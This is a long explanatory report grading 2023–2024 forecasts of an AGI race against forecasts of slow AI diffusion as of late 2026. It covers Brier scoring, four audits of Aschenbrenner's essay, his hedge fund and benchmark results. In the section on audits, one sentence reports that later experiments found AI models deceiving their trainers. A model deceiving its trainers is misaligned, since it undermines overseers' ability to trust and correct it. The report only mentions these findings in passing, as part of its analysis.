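# How the 2023–2024 forecasts of an AGI race and of slow AI diffusion had fared by the end of 2026

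## Who made the forecasts, and what did they claim?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger language model, in March 2023. Over the next two years, researchers, investors and economists published forecasts of where the technology would lead, and two camps among them disagreed sharply. The AGI-race camp expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, within a few years. It also expected states to compete for AGI, since the winner would hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or dominate any rival. The normal-technology camp expected AI to matter roughly as much as electricity or the internet did. It expected the effects to be large but to come slowly, because people and firms take years to change how they work.

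Both names are labels of convenience. The second comes from an April 2025 essay, but most of the writers grouped under that name had published earlier, on different questions, without treating one another as allies.

### The AGI-race camp

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the fullest statement of the race view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Each step of his argument depends on the one before.

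The chain starts with computing power. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* he counts orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, of what he calls effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × gain from better algorithms

Because the factors multiply, their OOMs can be added together. GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation to train as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Aschenbrenner estimated that growth in computation added about half an OOM a year and better algorithms added another half. He expected three to six OOMs on top of GPT-4 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, a factor of 100,000. Those rates give only four OOMs in four years, so reaching five requires either faster growth or counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

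He translated OOMs into abilities with an analogy he admitted was imperfect. GPT-2 performed like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should carry models past people with doctorates. He also expected progress from "unhobbling", which meant removing obvious handicaps from models that already have the raw ability. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equated to a few minutes of human thought; millions of tokens would equal months. A model that could think for that long and operate a computer would become a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee and completes projects by itself.

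From this he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Later in the same chapter he wrote more firmly, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." He also gave two definitions of AGI. One was a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. The other, a much higher standard, was a system that could automate nearly every job people do remotely. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw a real chance that progress would stall and leave AI about as important as the internet.

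The next step in Aschenbrenner's forecast was the automation of AI research itself. He thought that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, who would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, might follow AGI by about a year. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models because they lack computing power, and that a shortage of chips would constrain automated researchers too. Aschenbrenner replied that automated researchers would work faster than academics, choose better problems, and find ways around the shortage. He allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which would cause a delay of a couple of years.

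In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed most of a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign, and 292 of its own troops died. Aschenbrenner's reasoning was that superintelligent researchers would fit decades of weapons development into those one to three years. He thought the lead might even let its holder disarm a nuclear power. This forecast is conditional, and nobody can test it until someone builds a superintelligence.

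He did not think an American victory was certain. Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier US laboratories, and he expected Western firms to gain an advantage in algorithms equivalent to having a training cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But China could make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which he thought was good enough, and it built power plants far faster than the United States. Unless those firms improved their security, China could also steal their algorithms.

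Aschenbrenner therefore predicted, as the last step in his argument, that the US government would run "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presented this in Situational Awareness' *The Project* as a prediction rather than a wish. He left the project's legal form open. The government need not nationalise the AI firms, and might instead deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud providers. He was more specific about other parts of the project. He expected the leading laboratories to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

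These forecasts depended on investment arriving on time. In its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Situational Awareness projected that the largest training cluster of about 2026 would hold the equivalent of a million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023), draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Worldwide AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026 and could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. It also projected that a big technology company would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by "mid-2026". That date rested on OpenAI's run rate, which had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and which the forecast assumed would be $10 billion in early 2025. Tenfold growth at that pace takes about 20 months, which would put the milestone in autumn 2026. The estimate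 also applies a start-up's growth rate to companies like Google and Microsoft.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also gave a short timeline in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He thought it could then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the lead. But he also wrote at length about constraints that intelligence cannot hurry, such as the pace of experiments, missing data and human institutions, which puts part of his argument close to that of the slow-diffusion camp.

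### The normal-technology camp

In June 2024, within weeks of Aschenbrenner's essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the first step of his argument. They wrote that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They argued that "scaling laws" describe how well a model predicts the next word, and that no comparable law predicts which new abilities will appear with the next tenfold increase in scale. Trends can also end without warning, as the rise in aircraft speeds did in the 1970s. Scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude, or it might already be over. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) described the history of AI as a ladder of generality, and they could not say how many steps remained before a system could do any job as well as a person. They doubted that developers would keep building larger models, though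 they expected training computation to keep growing for a time.

This contradicts Aschenbrenner less than it seems to, because much of his forecast depends on unhobbling and new algorithms as well as scaling. The two sides could disagree about how far trends extend and both still be right on the literal claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor had a second argument, about use rather than ability. The models of 2024 already made many applications possible, they wrote, but cost and other obstacles kept firms from building or adopting them. Other writers in the camp came to similar conclusions by quite different routes:

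- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) how much AI would add to total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour or capital does not explain. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The result was a gain of no more than 0.66% over the whole decade.
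- Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, argued in a report from the bank in June 2024 that AI cost too much for the problems it could solve. If important uses did not become apparent within 12 to 18 months, he said, investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade.
- David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024) who would pay for the chips. He took Nvidia's expected run rate of about $150 billion, doubled it to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubled it again to give the buyers a 50% margin.
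- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicted in March 2024 that the year would end with seven to ten models at GPT-4's level and no massive advance beyond it. He also expected no robust cure for false answers and only modest lasting adoption by companies.
- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied past industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He found that a country gained power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy over decades, and much less by inventing it first.

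Marcus doubted the technology, while Covello doubted its economics. Cahn thought that AI would be transformative but that many investors would still lose money on it. Ding's claim is about nations and would hold even if technical progress were very rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor later rejected the word "sceptic". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they placed their expectations for AI's effect on labour towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. A single breakthrough or failure could therefore count against one member of this camp without affecting the others' claims.

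### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025, set out the causal model that best connects these writers, after most of them had published. In the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. This report does not grade either text because both came too late to count as forecasts of 2023–2024, but they are useful because they make explicit what the earlier authors often left unsaid.

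Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. They later split diffusion into early use and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and extreme personalisation.

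Each stage has its own speed limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve because every round of learning on real roads had to be safe. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Wide availability also doesn't mean heavy use. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The historical model is electricity, because factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around production lines. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on the 2025 debate, links this emphasis on diffusion to Ding's book.

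Aschenbrenner had seen the same obstacle. He wrote in Situational Awareness that the intermediate models preceding his remote worker would need "tons of schlep", tedious work on processes and infrastructure, before firms got value from them. He thought that a good enough agent would make most of this work unnecessary, since a company could take it on like a new colleague. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the camps. If he is right, more capable models will eventually remove the barriers to adoption, perhaps abruptly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barriers lie in institutions, liability, tacit knowledge and the need for real-world trials, and that a more capable model does not remove them. So slow diffusion alone would not refute Aschenbrenner before his remote worker exists, and high benchmark scores would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

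### The claims to test

The claims below range from dated quantities to statements with no deadline at all, which call for different grading rules.

| Author | Date | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer ("strikingly plausible") | 2027 |
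| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | The largest training cluster has about 1 million H100-equivalents and draws about 1 GW | About 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | A big technology company reaches a $100 billion AI run rate | Mid-2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Western algorithms are worth a 10 to 100 times bigger cluster, unless China steals them | "In a few years" |
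| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | The US government has some form of AGI project | 2027–2028 |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | A lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be militarily decisive | None; conditional |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could arrive | 2026 at the earliest |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | June 2024 | Scaling alone will not produce AGI | None |
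| Acemoglu | May 2024 | AI adds no more than 0.66% to total factor productivity | About 2034 |
| Covello | June 2024 | Investors may lose enthusiasm if important uses do not appear | Mid to late 2025 |
| Cahn | June 2024 | The industry needs about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending | None |
| Marcus | March 2024 | No massive advance on GPT-4; modest lasting corporate adoption | End of 2024 |
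| Ding | 2024 | National advantage comes from wide diffusion, over decades | None |

### What the two sides agreed on in 2025

In July 2025, authors from both sides met at a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to look for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November, listed eleven points of agreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were co-authors, but Aschenbrenner was not.

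The statement's central concept is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave as a normal technology and spread fairly gradually. If developers built and deployed it within a decade, the result would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would then have failed or lost its use. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 is earlier than all of these, but he was forecasting less capable AI.

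They also agreed that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. On policy, they wanted independent audits and more technical expertise in government, and they opposed giving current AI control over critical systems.

The two groups still disagreed about what would happen later. Kapoor and colleagues record that the *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI more likely than not within a decade, with a sharp acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They did not think a laboratory could produce strong AGI by itself, because such a system would have to learn from long contact with the world. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that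 this would become more likely if AI systems began to improve themselves.

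## How can a vague or conditional forecast be scored?

A forecast that gives a probability and a date can be scored with arithmetic alone. Few writers in either camp gave both, so most of their claims need rules for deciding which outcomes would confirm or refute them. Scorers have to set these rules before they know the results, because anyone who already knows the outcome can find a reading of the claim that fits it.

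### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events to which she gave 70% occur. Testing this takes many forecasts. Even if she correctly gives 70% to each of ten independent events, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

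The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that also rewards forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones. For a single yes-or-no event, its usual form is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.37 if she says 70% to sound bold.

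### What number is "strikingly plausible"?

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He attached no number. Three readings seem fair, and they lead to very different scores:

| Reading | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If a rival said 40%, the winner depends on which probability the scorer assigns to Aschenbrenner's forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0.16, so Aschenbrenner wins on the 30% reading and loses on the other two. If it does happen, the rival scores 0.36 and those results are reversed.

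Research on verbal probabilities suggests that readers would not agree on what probability a vague phrase means. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that his office had warned in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested phrases from the UN climate panel's reports, which define "very likely" as more than 90%. Readers tended to give less extreme numbers than the definitions required, even with the definitions in front of them.

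Aschenbrenner's other wording gives some clues to the probability he meant by "strikingly plausible". The same chapter of *Situational Awareness* calls a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars "very likely" by the end of 2027 and one costing over $100 billion only "plausible". So "plausible" means less probable than "very likely", though "strikingly" must raise the probability somewhat. In a podcast interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he said that "a lot of the time I'm trying to tell the modal story". A modal story is the single most likely path, and its probability can be well under 50% when many paths are open. But his statement that "we are on course" for AGI by 2027 suggests a higher figure. The phrase also has no settled meaning among forecasters who expect fast progress, since *AI 2027* uses it for the arrival of superintelligence by the end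 of the decade.

The safest rule is to give Brier scores only to forecasts published as numbers, and to judge forecasts made in words only by whether the event happened. This applies to sceptics too. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would produce AGI. If it did, their Brier score would be 0.98 if they meant a 1% chance and 0.90 if they meant 5%.

### The verdict scale

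| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The event happened by its deadline, or the outcome came within a quarter of the forecast number |
| Partly right | A separate part of the claim came true, or the outcome missed the number by more than a quarter but less than a factor of two |
| Wrong | The deadline passed without the event, the number missed by more than that, or events have already refuted the claim |
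| Not yet due | The deadline or the condition still lay ahead on 4 December 2026 |
| Cannot be scored | The wording sets no test, or no public evidence could settle the claim |

The margins are arbitrary, but they are the same for both camps. A milestone, such as $100 billion of revenue, is met however far the result exceeds it, and a ceiling, such as Acemoglu's 0.66%, holds however far the result falls below it.

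Most disputes will come from vague terms. Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" and left its legal form open. A prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, made this testable by listing conditions that all had to hold, including the move of the core research team to a secure location. It also replaced his "few hundred researchers" with at least 200. Traders at one point gave it a 35% chance. But such a list is harder to satisfy than "some form", so a market can resolve "no" even when the original forecast comes true. Scorers should therefore use the author's own definition first. Where he gave none, a good substitute is the rule in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), which uses the meaning a careful reader would have drawn in 2024 and ignores any narrower one the author could retreat to later. Where two fair readings produce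 different verdicts, as with the $100 billion revenue forecast, scorers should record both.

Some claims depend on a condition that nobody has met. Situational Awareness says that a lead of only months on superintelligence could decide a war. Since nobody has superintelligence, the verdict on that claim is "not yet due". The forecast of when superintelligence will arrive gets its own verdict. Otherwise, a scorer could penalize Aschenbrenner twice if superintelligence arrives late, or credit his military theory because a benchmark score rose.

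Before its deadline, a forecast that something will happen can be proved right but not wrong, and the reverse is true of a forecast that something won't happen. For example, the essay dates the government project to "27/28" in one place and "late 26/27/28" in another, so a fair deadline is the last day of 2028. If Washington had already started the project, the forecast would be right, but the project's absence in December 2026 doesn't make it wrong. An interim scorecard therefore favors forecasters who predict events, most of whom belong to the AGI-race camp. It puts economists like Acemoglu at a disadvantage, because his ceiling could be exceeded at any time but can't be confirmed until about 2034. Claims that something will never happen, such as the one about scaling, can be scored only if they are refuted.

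Forecasts of secret theft are even harder to score. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal American laboratories' work and thought its infiltration would inevitably be discovered at some point. But thieves don't announce their success, and victims may prefer to keep quiet. In the comments on *How did Leopold do?*, an audit of Aschenbrenner's essay by Harris (2026), one reader doubted that the public should expect to have the evidence by now. Harris had also posted a reply written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which pointed to Linwei Ding's conviction in January 2026 for stealing Google's chip secrets. That case proves that espionage happens, but not that China has the trained parameters of a frontier model. The forecast can be scored if an infiltration is publicly discovered, but undetected theft can't be scored, and a lack of public reports isn't evidence for either side.

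Linked claims also distort the count. Forecasts of larger clusters, more chip production, more electricity use and more investment all come true if companies keep spending on AI, so getting all four right amounts to roughly one good judgement. In Aschenbrenner's longer argument, each step depends on the one before. If each of four steps has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four happening is only 41%. Dubach calls this a "series-circuit argument", in which one failed component breaks the whole circuit. One failed step does break the argument for the conclusion, but a wrong political forecast late in the chain doesn't make an earlier technical forecast wrong. So each step gets its own verdict, with a note wherever several verdicts rest on one assumption.

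Finally, scoring requires choosing which claims to count. Only one of the eight claims taken from Aschenbrenner and Amodei has no deadline, compared with three of the six from the normal-technology camp. A simple tally of errors would therefore put the camp that gave more deadlines at a disadvantage. To avoid this, this report gives all fourteen claims a verdict and treats a high share of "cannot be scored" verdicts as a weakness in a forecaster's record.

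### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If Aschenbrenner's warning about espionage led the laboratories to secure their models, and no theft followed, his forecast would look wrong because the laboratories had acted on it.

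A forecast should be graded against what happened, and any influence it had on events should be recorded separately, with evidence. Otherwise, anyone whose warning failed could claim that it had prevented the disaster. The essay is a good test case because its author wanted officials to act on it, and he also set up an investment fund to profit if he was right.

Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials passed around Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and that he held private discussions with some policymakers. Within three weeks of publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had summarized it in ten takeaways for a general audience. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought as he read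 it that a general might see it and demand action. But *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, August 2024), published on the national security site Lawfare, argued that Aschenbrenner's timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Good evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced policy, and was not merely read, would be a memo or draft order that cites it, or an official's testimony that it changed a decision. It would also help if a plan changed only after the people who wrote it had read the essay, or if a policy included details peculiar to Aschenbrenner, such as merged laboratories and researchers in a secure facility. General talk of beating China proves little because, according to one AI governance expert who spoke to Goldman, the essay packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories.

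By these standards, the case for influence on government is weak. Dubach notes that the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 executive order on AI for science, explicitly invoked the Manhattan Project, but people had been making that comparison long before 2024. The same administration scrapped a rule limiting AI chip exports in May 2025, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% cut, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. Perhaps officials accepted the idea of a race but ignored the security advice. Aaronson feared something like this, and told Goldman that people who wanted acceleration regardless of the consequences would use the essay whatever its author believed. Goldman's profile includes no example of a government decision made because of the essay.

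Aschenbrenner's hedge fund offers better evidence. When he announced the essay, he said that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." He launched the fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time, with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Filings released in February 2026 showed about $5.5 billion of exposure to US shares. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) described large positions in electricity generation and computing capacity, the two bottlenecks that the essay's argument implied.

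A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained to Goldman that talk of a race to AGI becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy", and that a fund of this size provides meaningful capital. The complaint is partly right. When a fund buys existing shares, its money goes to the sellers rather than into a data centre, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise money. A private stake in a company such as Anthropic can finance it more directly. But the boom was under way before the fund existed. The essay mentions a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were already planning a cluster costing more than $100 billion.

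There is clearer evidence that Aschenbrenner affected prices, at least by keeping some from moving. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and AI shares fell sharply. According to Graham Duncan, an investor in Aschenbrenner's fund, another major technology fund held off selling after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Duncan is not a neutral witness, but he describes a specific decision and a reason for it.

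By July 2026 the fund's influence was hurting it. It had grown to $45 billion at its peak, and *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three to one, a 25% fall in the holdings wipes out the investors' money. Memory-chip stocks fell by about 30%, rival traders bet that the fund would have to sell, and its sales to satisfy the banks pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared it to a bank run. He sold most of the public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below market value. The fund lost 67% in July and kept about $10 billion, including the stake in Anthropic.

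The fund's returns don't show whether the essay's forecasts were right, because an investor can go broke despite being right about where AI is going, or make a fortune because other investors come to share a belief that later proves false. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that the fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, which still left it up 88.5% for the year to September. The quality of its research can't have changed that much between June and September. The market changed, and borrowing multiplied the effect. The fund had bought back into AI by 30 September, as Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reported, and its largest disclosed shareholding lost 58% in October.

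The fund does give its founder, Aschenbrenner, an interest in being believed. Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner's policy advice would raise the value of many of his holdings, and that the disclosure rules for financial analysts don't cover essays. The fund owned a large stake in Anthropic when it projected, in its third-quarter letter, that the company's run rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more cautious assumptions.

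Sceptical forecasts can work in the same way. If investors believe Covello's warning that AI costs too much for what it does, they may cut spending, progress may slow, and the warning will look prescient. A manager who expects AI to spread slowly may put off buying it. A warning can also defeat itself. Companies may respond to Cahn's question about who will pay for the chips by finding paying customers sooner. The market falls of 2026 show that investors act on worries about AI. In July traders worried about infrastructure spending without clear returns, close to what Covello and Cahn had described two years earlier. By autumn the worry was a slowdown in AI development, which NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) linked partly to comments by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That is some evidence that prominent people can weaken a boom by what they say. It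 doesn't show that Covello or Cahn did so, and claims about their influence need the same proof as claims about Aschenbrenner's.

### Four audits of one essay

At least four people have graded Situational Awareness.

| Audit | Evidence up to | What it grades | Use of AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Delisle | June 2025 | Computation, algorithms, investment, chips, revenue and power | None mentioned | Pace roughly as forecast, revenue behind |
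| Harris | March 2026 | The whole essay, by theme | Claude graded; Google's Gemini criticised the grades | Investment ahead, revenue and government response behind |
| Dubach | 21 May 2026 | Technology, politics and the control of AI | None mentioned | Technology forecasts mostly held up, political ones mostly did not |
| Edison | June 2026 | Eight selected claims | AI helped with research and drafting | Three on track, one wrong, two open, two too early |

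Delisle checked the growth in effective compute one component at a time and, as Edison reports, found the pace "roughly supported". This audit is the narrowest and the easiest to check, but it leaves out the claims about China and Washington. Delisle also had to convert improvements in how models reason and use tools into equivalent computing power, which takes a lot of guesswork.

The auditors disagree partly because they grade different claims. Harris's audit found that the essay's warnings about poor safety and security had held up. Dubach thought its optimism about controlling AI had probably held up worst, because later experiments found models that deceived their trainers. Both judgements can be correct. Dubach also defines "forecast" loosely. He credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing AI data centres in the Gulf because he asked in an interview, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in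 the UAE?", but that rhetorical question was a warning, not a prediction. He also lists the chipmaker AMD's own estimate of its 2027 market as supporting evidence because AMD later repeated it.

Deadlines explain more of the difference. Harris judged the government's response to be behind schedule but noted that the date had not passed, and Edison marked the project "open". Dubach provisionally called most of the political programme unfulfilled or reversed. He also said that Aschenbrenner had predicted "full nationalisation", although Aschenbrenner's essay says that the project need not take that form. On the verdict scale above, all three should have said "not yet due".

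The revenue forecast shows how the choice of which forecasts to grade affects the total. In an audit three months before the forecast's date, Harris compared revenue of $60 billion with the predicted $100 billion and called the forecast Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad, and Harris softened the wording. Edison agreed that revenue was behind on any accounting but left it out of the graded list. If Edison had counted it as a second failure, the headline would have been three on track and two wrong.

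The only claim Edison marked "wrong" was that open-weight models would fade and leave America with a lasting advantage in algorithms. That verdict depends on reading the claim broadly. Aschenbrenner might have meant only that the very best models would stay private, which they had, and Edison admits this. A commenter argued that investors plainly thought the leading companies had something worth protecting. Edison's best idea was to publish in advance what would change each verdict, but in one case the standard changed between the verdict and the test. Edison marked the claim that models would overtake college graduates "on track" because of benchmark scores, then set a much harder test by saying the claim would become wrong if models could not finish most entry-level tasks without human cleanup.

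AI graders have their own problems. Claude relied on web searches, so it could repeat errors in the press, and Gemini's two rounds of criticism could catch bad reasoning more easily than missing evidence. Claude was also judging the progress of several companies that included its own maker, Anthropic. Human readers caught at least one large gap, the audit's neglect of the contest between the United States and China, and Harris added a section on it. When someone pointed out Delisle's earlier audit, Harris said it looked more careful.

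The four audits are also not fully independent. Edison relied on Delisle for the trend in effective compute and on Harris for revenue, so an error in either would carry over into Edison's audit.

All four grade only one camp's forecasts. Edison compares Aschenbrenner's date for AGI with other forecasters' dates, but doesn't check how the sceptics' claims turned out. A high score for Aschenbrenner means little unless it is compared with what his opponents expected. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that training computation would keep growing for a while, so bigger clusters don't support his view over theirs. Only claims on which the camps expected different outcomes by the same date can do that, and there are fewer of these than the length of Aschenbrenner's essay would suggest.

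## Did AI capabilities advance as fast as predicted?

By late 2026, AI models had improved very quickly on problems with answers that a person or program can check, but had improved less on work that depends on judgment. How accurate each camp's forecasts look depends on the kind of work examined.

### Exams and puzzles

Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted in his introduction that by 2025/26 "these machines will outpace college graduates". He didn't say at which tasks, but he expected models to master one test, GPQA, "in the next generation or two". GPQA is a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions so specialised that scientists from other fields barely beat guessing after half an hour with Google. In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored about 60%, while people with doctorates in the relevant subject scored about 80%. His GPQA prediction came true six months later, in December 2024,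 when OpenAI reported a score of 87.7% for its o3 model.

Models have since beaten much harder tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. That score is from a revised set of 43 problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably explain little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%.

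ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to learning on the spot. It puts a model in small interactive games without instructions, so the model must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for the same model: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies. The 37-point gap came entirely from the software around the model, the kind of gain Aschenbrenner called unhobbling.

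These scores weaken an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made in June 2024 on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, partly because models did poorly on tests of unfamiliar tasks. If that were a firm limit, ARC-AGI-3 should have been among the last tests on which models scored well. Developers can train on similar games, though, so a high score doesn't prove that a model would learn an unfamiliar job equally well.

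A single test can also mislead because companies may tailor their models to it. Epoch's Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale. The best score rose 16.5 points in 21 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It rose another 24.7 points in the next 21 months, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The scores show no sign of a plateau, but the index has no natural unit, so a point can't be translated into an amount of useful work.

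### Was scaling hitting a wall?

Three groups of sceptics made different claims about scaling in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, "or we may already be ...", but they didn't predict that progress by other methods would stop. Marcus went further and said that returns from pure scaling would diminish. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that language models "are not a path towards human-level intelligence", however useful they might be.

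Marcus and LeCun were both critics, but they weren't allies. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and in a 2025 essay for Fortune he recalled the ridicule that followed. Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic," and LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

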